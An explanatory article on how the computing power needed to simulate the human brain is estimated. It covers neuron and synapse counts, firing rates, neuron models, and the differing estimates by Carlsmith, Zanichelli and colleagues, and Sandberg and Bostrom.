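# The Computing Power Needed to Simulate the Human Brain: How It Is Estimated and What the Estimates Show

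## What is being estimated: neurons, synapses and operations per second

Estimates of the brain's computing power state how many operations per second a machine would need to perform to model a human brain or match its abilities. Researchers have published such estimates since the mid-twentieth century, ranging from about 10^12 operations per second to 10^43 for a model that would follow single molecules. Neuroscientists use them to judge whether a planned model of brain tissue will fit on an available machine. Forecasters of artificial intelligence use them to gauge how much hardware human-level performance might require. Carlsmith (2020) surveyed the evidence for that second purpose in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy.

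Estimates differ partly because "the computing power of the brain" can mean three quantities. Simulation compute is the computing power needed to run a given model of the brain's mechanisms, such as a network of simplified neurons wired roughly like the cortex. The functional estimate is the computing power sufficient to do what the brain does by any method, with or without simulated neurons. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train such a system on data.

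The unit for all three is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The simulation estimate and the functional estimate are rates, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), because a machine that does the brain's job has to work in real time, as the brain does. Training compute is a total, in FLOP, and a small machine could reach the same total over years as a large one over weeks. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train. Classifying ten pictures a second takes 10^11 FLOP/s, and a machine of that speed would have needed about three years to train the network.

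### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron receives signals mostly through branching extensions called dendrites and sends them along a single long fiber called the axon. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, the spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other cells. There it can trigger the release of a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron. Modelers usually reduce the size of this effect to one number per synapse, the synaptic weight. The weights change with past activity on both sides of the synapse, which is part of how the brain learns.

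The human brain is usually estimated to have 86 billion neurons. The accepted figure was about 100 billion for half a century, until a new method gave a lower one (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016, *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells*). The method dissolves brain tissue and counts the cell nuclei in the resulting suspension. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, pointed out that the newer figure comes from only four brains, all from men, and that the 95% confidence interval for the male average is 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same method, gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the gap. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the figure and stressed how hard post-mortem work on human brains is, but also recommended using the figure with caution.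 The dispute matters little for estimates of computing power, since the whole range from 61 to 99 billion spans less than a factor of two.

Many brain models cover only the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, puts the number of neurons there at 16 billion, or 19% of the brain's total, with individual counts in three studies ranging from about 7 to 32 billion.

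Synapses are harder to count. Most estimates fall between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. A synapse is 200 to 500 nanometers across, visible only under an electron microscope, and begins to decay soon after death, so researchers count the synapses in small blocks of tissue and scale up by volume. The density they use varies. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses 6.6 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimeter for the whole cortex. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports an average equivalent to 4.1 × 10^8 in one human cortical region and cites 4.9 × 10^8 in another. Dendritic spines, the small protrusions that carry most of the excitatory synapses, provide a rough check. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives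 about 10^14 of them in the human cortex, which is closer to the lower end of the range.

The largest uncertainty is how often neurons fire. Some can exceed 100 spikes per second, and several older estimates used 100 as the average. Recordings from living brains mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10 per second, and even these may be too high, because electrodes pick up active neurons more readily than quiet ones. *Neuron firing rates in humans*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, suggests that around 90% of neurons are nearly silent in such experiments, and that many reported averages are therefore about ten times too high.

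The brain's energy use gives an independent check on the average firing rate. Each spike lets charged atoms leak across the cell membrane, and the cell must use ATP, its chemical fuel, to pump them back. AI Impacts describes a calculation that the neuroscientist Peter Lennie published in 2003. The cortex has about 3.9 × 10^20 molecules of ATP per minute for this pumping, one spike uses about 2.2 × 10^9 molecules, and Lennie assumed 1.9 × 10^10 cortical neurons. Dividing the supply per second by the ATP needed for one spike in every neuron gives 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. When Lennie chose every parameter to understate the energy a spike uses, he still got only 0.94. AI Impacts extended the result to the whole brain. The cortex has about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy, so neurons elsewhere should fire more often, and the average rises to 0.29, or 1.82 on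 a high estimate. This extension is a considerable simplification, because it assumes that energy use scales with firing rate and volume in the same way throughout the brain. Still, the result makes an average of 100 spikes per second hard to defend. AI Impacts settles on 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and Carlsmith on 0.1 to 1, though several of the neuroscientists he consulted preferred values up to 10.

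An average firing rate leaves out when the spikes arrive. A spike lasts about a millisecond, and whether the receiving neuron fires depends partly on whether its inputs coincide. To capture this timing, a model has to advance in small time steps. With steps of one millisecond, a program updates each neuron 1,000 times per simulated second, even if the neuron fires only once in that second.

The brain runs on about 20 watts. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* assigns 20 watts to the cortex alone, but the 44% share above would give the cortex only about 9 watts in a 20-watt brain. The same paper says that only a fraction of the power goes into computation, and that the rest has other uses, including communication between neurons.

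### What a machine's rating leaves out

A computer stores a floating-point number as a set of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. A petascale machine can do about 10^15 FLOP/s, and an exascale machine about 10^18. Carlsmith's two reference points from 2020 are the V100, a graphics processor with about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with about 4 × 10^17. Fugaku could do in one second what a V100 does in a little over an hour. These ratings also depend on the precision of the numbers. The standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, but Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for a synaptic weight, and many processors do low-precision arithmetic faster.

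These are peak figures, the most a machine could do if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time. Sustained performance is the rate it actually achieves, which depends on the program. If a machine has a peak of 10^16 FLOP/s and its units spend 90% of the time waiting for data, it sustains 10^15. An estimate of what a brain model needs should therefore be compared with the machine's sustained performance, which is harder to find than the peak.

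Memory is often the reason for the waiting, and a lack of it sometimes rules out a model altogether. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses take up 100 terabytes. According to Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes for the synaptic weights of a brain-sized model. He had nowhere to store the model's anatomy, so his program regenerated it at every time step. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that a mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single recent graphics processor is fast enough for that, but it holds at most 288 gigabytes, so memory alone calls for four to seven of them.

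When a model runs on many processors, they have to exchange spikes, because connected neurons are often on different chips. If each exchange takes 5 milliseconds and the model needs one for every simulated millisecond, the simulation runs at least five times slower than the brain, however fast the processors do arithmetic. Moving data also uses energy, even within one machine. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a 2026 paper, cites figures of about 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, more than 60,000 times as much. Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory and communication are adequate, so he warns that a computer that meets one of his FLOP/s figures could still fall short.

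Slowdown is the computer time a simulation takes divided by the biological time it covers, so a slowdown of 1 is real time. In 2013 a supercomputer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network about 1% the size of the human brain, a slowdown of 2,400.

### Simulation and emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes simulation from emulation, two terms it takes from computer science. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, though its internal workings may be completely different. An emulation also reproduces the system's internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of description.

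They also state the distinction mathematically. A system has a state x(t) that changes with its inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabeling of states. This extra condition excludes a model whose outputs match only because G converts an unrelated internal process into the right answers.

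No brain model is likely to pass the strict test. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny difference in the starting state grows until the original and the copy diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy then behaves in a way the original might have. For most of the roadmap they use a simpler definition, in which an emulation has all the relevant properties of the system and a simulation has only some. They leave open which properties are relevant, and call this a crucial issue. A program that emulates an old computer copies the contents of its memory and how the processor changes them but ignores the electronics, whereas nobody yet knows which details of a brain can be ignored.

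Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions closely, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. They also define a threshold, the "minimal brain emulation", with criteria that include the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the resolution in time, and they reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons. A model that passes the threshold is a candidate emulation, but has not been shown to be accurate. They judge that emulation of mouse and human brains is still at the proof-of-concept stage, and that the runs approaching human scale are feasibility tests with simplified neurons. A model can therefore have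 as many neurons as a person, and need correspondingly large computing power, without emulating anyone's brain.

### Why a brain has no FLOP/s rating of its own

A processor can be rated in operations per second because its designers gave it a known number of arithmetic units and a clock that drives them. A brain has no such units or clock, so its rating depends on what an analyst counts as an operation. Carlsmith notes that an "operation" is only a step from input to output that the analyst has chosen to treat as basic. Counting the opening and closing of ion channels gives far more operations per second than counting spikes at synapses, and neither count shows how many FLOP would replace one of the operations.

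The brain's own algorithm may not correspond to a single amount of computation, because the same system can be modelled at several levels of detail. Carlsmith illustrates this with the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that engineers understand completely, running the video game *Donkey Kong*. One programmer might model each transistor, another the logic gates built from transistors, and a third only the additions that the gates carry out. All three models would produce the same game but require very different amounts of computation, and no fact about the chip makes one of them the chip's own algorithm. Choosing the lowest level does not solve the problem. A transistor-by-transistor model of a V100 would require far more than the 10^14 FLOP/s that the V100 is known to perform, so this method would give the wrong figure.

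One could instead estimate the minimum FLOP/s that any program would need to do what a brain does, whether or not the program resembles the brain. This quantity is better defined, but studying a brain does not reveal it. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in the area is made of steel. A builder can work out from the steel bridge that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not the smallest number that would do. Nor is the steel bridge simply "equivalent" to some number of bricks.

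Nick Beckstead's suggestion is the most promising attempt Carlsmith discusses to define a single number. It allows only algorithms whose every state corresponds to a state of the brain and whose every step mirrors a change in the brain, which would exclude shortcuts with no biological counterpart. Carlsmith thinks something like this might work, but someone would still have to decide how exact the correspondence must be and which operations count as basic, and the resulting number would depend on both decisions.

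A figure in FLOP/s means little unless its author names the model or task behind it. For example, Zanichelli and colleagues considered two models for their mouse estimate, one that treats a neuron as a single point and one that divides it into five connected compartments. Their figures range from 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, a thirteenfold difference.

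## Counting the operations: neurons, synapses and firing rates

The usual estimate of simulation compute adds the cost of spikes arriving at synapses to the cost of working out when each neuron fires:

FLOP/s = (synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron)

Each spike reaches all the synapses along a neuron's axon, so multiplying the number of synapses in the brain by the average firing rate gives the number of spikes arriving at synapses per second. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, Carlsmith gets 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second. This calculation is accurate only if neurons with many synapses fire about as often as the rest.

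A program can model a spike's arrival with a single addition, by adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or does not. Artificial neural networks do multiply, because their units pass on graded values that resemble firing rates. They use two FLOP per connection, one multiplication and one addition, but each value stands for several spikes, so the number of FLOP per spike is probably below two.

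Carlsmith uses 1 FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse as his low figure and 100 as his high one. A real synapse changes the voltage gradually, as its channels open and close over some milliseconds. In a 2010 estimate, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike for this time course. The rest of the 100 is a margin, partly for the randomness of real synapses, where a spike may release no transmitter. Drawing a random number for each arriving spike should take little computation. However, the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that it is an open question whether the brain uses this randomness in more complex ways.

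### What a simulator computes for one neuron

The second part of the formula depends on the neuron model. Most models describe the membrane voltage with differential equations, which a program solves in small time steps.

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has one variable, the voltage V. At each step of length Δt the program computes

V ← V + (Δt/τ) × (V_rest − V + R × I)

where I is the summed input from the synapses, R is the resistance of the membrane, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting value V_rest. If V has passed a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. Once the constants have been combined in advance, this takes about four arithmetic operations and one comparison.

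Izhikevich's model adds a second variable, u, for the neuron's recovery after a spike. With voltage in millivolts and time in milliseconds, its equations are

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I
du/dt = a(bv − u)

When v reaches 30, the program sets v to c and adds d to u. A modeler can choose a, b, c and d to reproduce firing patterns that the simpler model does not, such as bursts of spikes. One step takes about a dozen operations.

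The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from 1952, represents the ion channels that produce the spike:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

The three subtracted terms are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. The variables m, h and n describe how far the channels' gates are open, and each follows its own equation of the form dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V)m. Each time step therefore updates four variables (V, m, h and n), and most of the computation goes into calculating the opening and closing rates α and β, which contain exponentials of the voltage.

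The most often quoted figures for the computation that neuron models require come from *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004), which compares models for large simulations. Carlsmith cites them as 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond for integrate-and-fire and similar models and 1,200 for Hodgkin-Huxley. A blog post on Izhikevich's model, *Simple Model of Spiking Neurons*, lists 5 for integrate-and-fire and 13 for Izhikevich's own model. Zanichelli and colleagues also draw on later work and give wider ranges.

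| Neuron model | Variables | FLOP per ms, from Izhikevich | FLOP per ms, from Zanichelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 | 5 | 4 to 40 |
| Izhikevich | 2 | 13 | 10 to 40 with coarse steps, hundreds or thousands for higher accuracy |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 4 | 1,200 | a few hundred to well over 1,000 |

Much of the gap between 13 and 1,200 comes from the time step. The Hodgkin-Huxley model uses 120 FLOP per step and takes ten steps per millisecond, whereas the 13 FLOP model covers a full millisecond in one step. Per step, the Hodgkin-Huxley model needs only about nine times as many operations.

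A fair comparison has to give each model a time step short enough for an accurate answer. Skocik and Long did this for regularly spiking neurons in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, using three standard methods of solving the equations. Integrate-and-fire still needed the least computation, but the Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models needed about as much as each other. Izhikevich's model can also behave differently when the time step changes, so a modeler who tunes it at 1 millisecond cannot assume that it will fire the same way at 0.1 milliseconds.

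Shorter time steps require more computation for every model. If each update takes the same number of operations, halving the step doubles the computation. *The step size impact on the computational cost of spiking neuron* (2017) found that the measured amount of computation follows a power law in the step length. *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected* reports that it also depends on the length of the simulated period and the firing rate. A published figure for computation per millisecond is therefore usable only with its time step, and preferably with the accuracy achieved.

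### A worked estimate

The table below adds the operations for synapses and neurons in a brain with 86 billion neurons. The synapse figures are within Carlsmith's ranges, and the neuron figures are from Izhikevich, converted to operations per second.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 10 | 100 |
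| Synapse cost, FLOP/s | 10^13 | 9 × 10^14 | 10^17 |
| Neuron model | integrate-and-fire | Izhikevich | Hodgkin-Huxley |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 5,000 | 13,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Neuron cost, FLOP/s | 4 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 10^17 |
| Total, FLOP/s | 4 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^17 |

When the inputs to the middle estimate are changed one at a time, the choice of neuron model has the largest effect. Using Hodgkin-Huxley neurons raises the total about fiftyfold, to 10^17. Allowing 100 FLOP per arrival instead of 10 raises it fivefold, and using the high value for either the synapse count or the firing rate doubles it. Assuming 99 billion neurons instead of 86 billion adds less than 10%.

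The firing rate has a small effect here because the range of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second is narrow. At 10 spikes per second, which some neuroscientists prefer, the middle total rises to 3 × 10^16. At 100, the average rate used in several older estimates, the total reaches 3 × 10^17, and the firing rate then matters more than the neuron model.

The neurons need as much computing power as the synapses, which are thousands of times more numerous. This is because the calculation counts operations for a synapse only when a spike arrives, less than once per second on average, but for a neuron 1,000 times per second. The neuroscientist Barak Pearlmutter expected the computing power for firing decisions to be negligible because synapses so greatly outnumber neurons, but Carlsmith points out that the difference in frequency can make up for the difference in number.

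### Charging for spikes or for time steps

A program can also update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. The computing power required then depends on the length of the step, not the firing rate. In the middle estimate, updating 3 × 10^14 synapses 1,000 times per second at 10 FLOP per update takes 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, compared with 9 × 10^14 in the event-driven version. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds raise this to 3 × 10^19. No input in the table above changes the estimate by that much.

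Some published estimates count this way. For a spiking network, the method in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap multiplies 10^15 synapses by 10 FLOP and 1,000 steps per second, which gives 10^19 FLOP per second. Their chart shows 10^18, an inconsistency that Carlsmith noticed.

Time-based updating has practical advantages, though it can seem wasteful. A synapse's effect rises and fades over several milliseconds, so it still has to be computed after the spike has passed. The program is also simpler, and graphics processors are good at applying the same operation to long arrays of numbers. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most simulation software for these processors still lacks event-driven functions. When many synapses on a neuron share the same time course, the program can avoid much of the work by keeping one decaying sum for all of them.

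Event-driven updating is harder to achieve for neurons than for synapses. Between inputs, the voltage of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron decays exponentially, so in principle a program can skip ahead to the next arriving spike and calculate the decay in one step. How much computation this saves depends on how often spikes arrive. In the middle estimate, each neuron has about 3,500 synapses and receives some 1,000 spikes per second, so updating it at every arrival takes no less computation than updating it every millisecond. In the low estimate, only about 116 spikes arrive per second, and skipping ahead could reduce the computation. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations have no such simple solution between inputs, and Zanichelli and colleagues accordingly describe the model as difficult to adapt to this approach. They add that in dense networks with high firing rates, the work of tracking events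 can cancel the benefit.

Many simulators therefore combine the two methods. In 2009, an IBM team described a cortical simulation that updated neurons at every step and synapses only when spikes arrived. The formula at the start of this section is based on the same approach.

### Carlsmith's mechanistic method

Carlsmith calls this general approach the mechanistic method. It estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. He judges how much detail is enough by looking at the signals that pass between cells. A process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only through the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out or summarize the rest of the cell's chemistry.

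His full formula has terms for standard neuron signaling, learning, and other signaling mechanisms. Standard signaling consists of the arrivals and firing decisions described above. He estimates 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second at 1 to 100 FLOP each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the arrivals alone. If the average firing rate were 10 spikes per second, the upper end would be 10^18 FLOP/s.

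He then argues that the same 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s could plausibly cover all standard signaling and learning together, and that the remaining mechanisms, such as signaling by glial cells, would not add a comparable amount. The upper end leaves room for this, since even Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would only double the computation required. The lower end provides just 116 FLOP/s for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and the additions at a neuron's synapses use all of it. An integrate-and-fire neuron with millisecond steps needs 5,000 FLOP/s, so a brain model can run on 10^13 FLOP/s only if it makes firing decisions with far fewer operations.

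Learning includes changes in synaptic weights, changes in how readily a neuron responds to its inputs, and the growth and loss of cells and connections. Whether the computation for learning fits within the range depends largely on how often the weights change. Under one common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger if its input arrives up to a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if the order is reversed. A program has to apply this rule when a spike arrives and again when the receiving neuron fires. At 10 FLOP each time, this adds 2 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which fits except near the lower end of the range. A rule that adjusted every weight every millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per adjustment, and would not fit.

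Carlsmith considers the range plausible but by no means established. Some of the experts he consulted were sympathetic to it and others were not, and he warns that his choice of experts may have favored lower figures. Earlier estimates that fall within the range add little support, because most of them also multiply the number of synapses by firing rates and would all be wrong if that method leaves out something important.

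### The 2025 figures for computing power and memory

In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of their report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that simulating the human brain requires about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The computing figure is 100 times the top of Carlsmith's range and 10,000 times his best guess of about 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of this type.

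In the report, Zanichelli and colleagues model single-point neurons as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and fades over time. They model five-compartment neurons as Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, with synapses that weaken temporarily with heavy use. To count the operations, they follow the approach of Skocik and Long and assume 16-bit arithmetic.

Most of the difference from Carlsmith comes from how often each synapse is counted. The 2025 estimate counts operations for every synapse at every time step, typically 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times per second. Carlsmith's calculation counts them 0.1 to 1 times per second. Each update takes few operations. If the brain has 2 × 10^14 synapses, 10^19 FLOP/s works out to 5 FLOP per synapse per step.

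The same distinction probably explains why the two versions of the 2025 work give different figures for the mouse brain. The full report gives about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the online summary gives 5 × 10^15 to 10^16. A mouse has about 70 million neurons. At the full report's 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, simulating them takes 2 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, close to that report's figure. The summary's figures for synapse density and brain volume imply about 2.2 × 10^11 synapses. Updating each of them 10,000 times per second at 2 to 5 FLOP per update takes 4 × 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, close to the summary's figure.

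Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven synapses to reduce the total by a couple of orders of magnitude or more, even if the neurons remain time-based. Neurons would then account for most of the computation in a simulation of the human brain. If each human neuron took as much computation as a mouse neuron, simulating them all would take between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is around the top of Carlsmith's range.

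The two estimates also cover different abilities. Carlsmith's range is supposed to include learning, whereas the 2025 models have no long-term plasticity and could not form new memories. The 2025 estimate, though larger, therefore covers less. It is a reasonable guide to the computing power a straightforward program would need today, but a poor guide to the minimum a spiking model would need.

Memory is less sensitive to these choices, because the weight of a silent synapse must still be stored. With 2 × 10^14 synapses, 1 to 3 petabytes is 5 to 15 bytes per synapse, or about one to four variables at the report's 4 bytes each. The 100 terabytes in the previous section covered only the weights, at one byte each.

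An event-driven program thus saves a lot of arithmetic but hardly any memory, and hardware trends make this imbalance worse. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator, which had 41 × 10^12 FLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory in 2004, with El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer with 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes. El Capitan is 42,400 times as fast but has only 540 times as much memory. That is enough memory for the human estimate. Its speed is not directly comparable with the 10^19 FLOP/s figure, because its rating is for 64-bit arithmetic and that figure assumes 16-bit numbers.

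### Common mistakes

The largest error comes from using a neuron's peak firing rate as its average. In 1998 Nick Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 spikes per second and 5 bits per spike to get about 10^17 operations per second. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same calculation gives 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15. Carlsmith notes that, by Lennie's energy figures, an average of even 13 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole body uses.

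Synapses are easy to count twice because each one belongs to two neurons. Adding the connections a neuron forms to those it receives, then multiplying by the number of neurons, counts every synapse at both ends and doubles the result. Double counting can also occur with published estimates of the computation per neuron, because some already include the neuron's synapses. Adding a separate synapse term to such an estimate counts the same work again, which nearly doubles the total when synapses account for most of the computation. The figure of 5 FLOP per millisecond for an integrate-and-fire neuron does not include synapses, since the equation takes the summed input I as given.

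Bits measure information and FLOP count arithmetic operations, so confusing them can make an estimate too high or too low. Bostrom's factor of 5 bits per spike made his result five times higher than one operation per spike would have. Robert Freitas's conversion in 1996 lowered his estimate instead. He took 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing 10 times per second, and counted this as 10^14 bits per second. He then divided by 64, because supercomputers of the time used 64-bit numbers, and got about 10^12 FLOP/s. But each spike arriving at a synapse needs its own addition, however few bits it carries, so his inputs give 10^14 FLOP/s at one FLOP per arrival.

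Information estimates do indicate how precise the numbers in this calculation need to be. One study that Carlsmith cites found that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits, and another source puts the resolution of the membrane voltage at 6 to 7 bits. Both fit within the 8 bits he suggests. However, lower precision does not reduce the number of additions.

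## Choosing how much biological detail to include

In the estimates so far, a neuron is modeled as one or a few electrical units and a synapse as little more than a stored number. Real neurons also have dendrites with their own electrical activity, thousands of kinds of protein, and chemical reactions that last for hours. A modeler has to decide which of these to include, and this choice affects the estimate more than any other. Published neuron counts differ by less than a factor of two, synapse counts by about ten, and plausible firing rates by about a hundred. The computing power needed rises by a factor of 10^28 from the least to the most detailed model for which Sandberg and Bostrom give a figure.

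### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted their levels from a scheme that John Fiala presented at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation in Oxford. For each level they multiply the number of quantities the model tracks by the operations per update and the updates per second. Level 4 is the exception, because its numbers multiply to 10^19 but the roadmap gives 10^18.

| Level | What the model represents | Quantities tracked | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
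|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in high-level modules, as in classic AI | 100 to 1,000 modules | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them | 10^7 connections | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Individual spiking neurons | 10^15 synapses | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
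| 5 | Adds ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Adds concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Adds concentrations of proteins, and gene expression | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 8 | Adds the states of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Adds where in the cell those complexes are | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
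| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | about 10^26 atoms, or fewer | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |

In an informal poll of about a dozen people at the workshop, the consensus was that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. The estimates for these levels range from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, a factor of ten million. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9. Carlsmith cautions that strong selection effects probably determined who attended.

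The jump from level 4 to level 5 comes from dividing each neuron into compartments, short stretches of dendrite or axon that the model treats as having a single voltage. A voltage applied at one point of a dendrite fades with distance x as V(x) = V_0 e^(−x/λ), where λ is typically 2 to 5 millimeters. Modelers usually make compartments a tenth to a twentieth of λ, so that neighbors differ only slightly in voltage, but heavy branching requires shorter ones, about 10 micrometers long. A neuron then has roughly as many compartments as synapses, about 10,000. Each compartment needs its own ion-channel equations, which take about 100 times as many operations as a synapse at level 4. The channels also open within about 0.1 milliseconds, so the time step has to be ten times shorter.

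The published estimate for level 5, 10^22 FLOP/s, is uncertain because the roadmap's figures are inconsistent. Its table lists 1,000 FLOP per compartment per millisecond, close to Izhikevich's 1,200 for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. For 10^15 compartments, that comes to 10^21 FLOP/s. The total is 10^22 if each of the ten steps in a millisecond takes 1,000 FLOP. An appendix lists only 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the same kind of model, apparently because it counts the 1,200 FLOP once per second instead of once per millisecond.

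From level 6 on, the model tracks chemicals as well as voltages. Sandberg and Bostrom assume ten times as many compartments, with 100 concentrations in each, and update every concentration 10,000 times per second. Tracking 1,000 substances instead of 100 multiplies the computation by another factor of ten, and so does giving each protein ten possible states. At level 10, the time step shrinks to a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, because the program has to follow molecules as they move. Estimates at this level of detail are extremely uncertain. In a 2018 talk that Carlsmith cites, the neuroscientist Henry Markram put a real-time molecular simulation of the brain at about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, more than thirteen orders of magnitude below the figure in the table.

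In the roadmap, memory requirements initially grow more slowly than computing requirements, from 8,000 terabytes at level 4 to 10,000 at level 5, so computing power is the main obstacle to adding electrical detail. Level 6 requires a million terabytes.

A modeler can leave out the detail below some level only if a simpler rule can summarize how the processes there affect those above. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Lasers have this property, so a physicist can predict how a beam grows and decays without following single atoms. A simulation of a turbulent fluid has to include the smallest eddies because the fluid lacks scale separation. Nobody has shown that the brain has such a cutoff, or where it would be. Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating one neuron, so small disturbances can sometimes affect behavior.

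### Computation in dendrites

The case for going beyond level 4 is strongest for dendrites. They contain voltage-dependent channels, so two inputs that arrive close together on the same branch can have a much larger effect than the sum of what each would do separately. Dendrites can also produce their own spikes. Carlsmith describes recordings from living animals in which dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. The researchers who made the recordings suggested that dendritic spikes might account for most of the energy that brain tissue uses. If they are right, the spikes presumably do something useful, because energy is scarce in the brain.

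David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure how complicated one neuron's response is. They took a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex, and gave it random synaptic inputs. They trained artificial neural networks to predict its spikes and voltage millisecond by millisecond. A network with seven layers of 128 channels succeeded, accounting for 94.6% of the variation in the voltage at the cell body. When the researchers removed the current through one type of synaptic channel, the NMDA receptor, from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from NMDA receptors, whose current depends on the local voltage in the dendrite.

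Carlsmith used a 2020 preprint of the study to calculate how much computing power this network needs. The first layer combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps into 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications and as many additions. The other six layers take 3.4 million more of each. The total is roughly 10 million of each per simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10^11 neurons, it is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times his best guess for the whole brain. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, had reached a similar estimate of about 10^21 FLOP/s in 2015 by counting possible computations in dendrites and other parts of the neuron.

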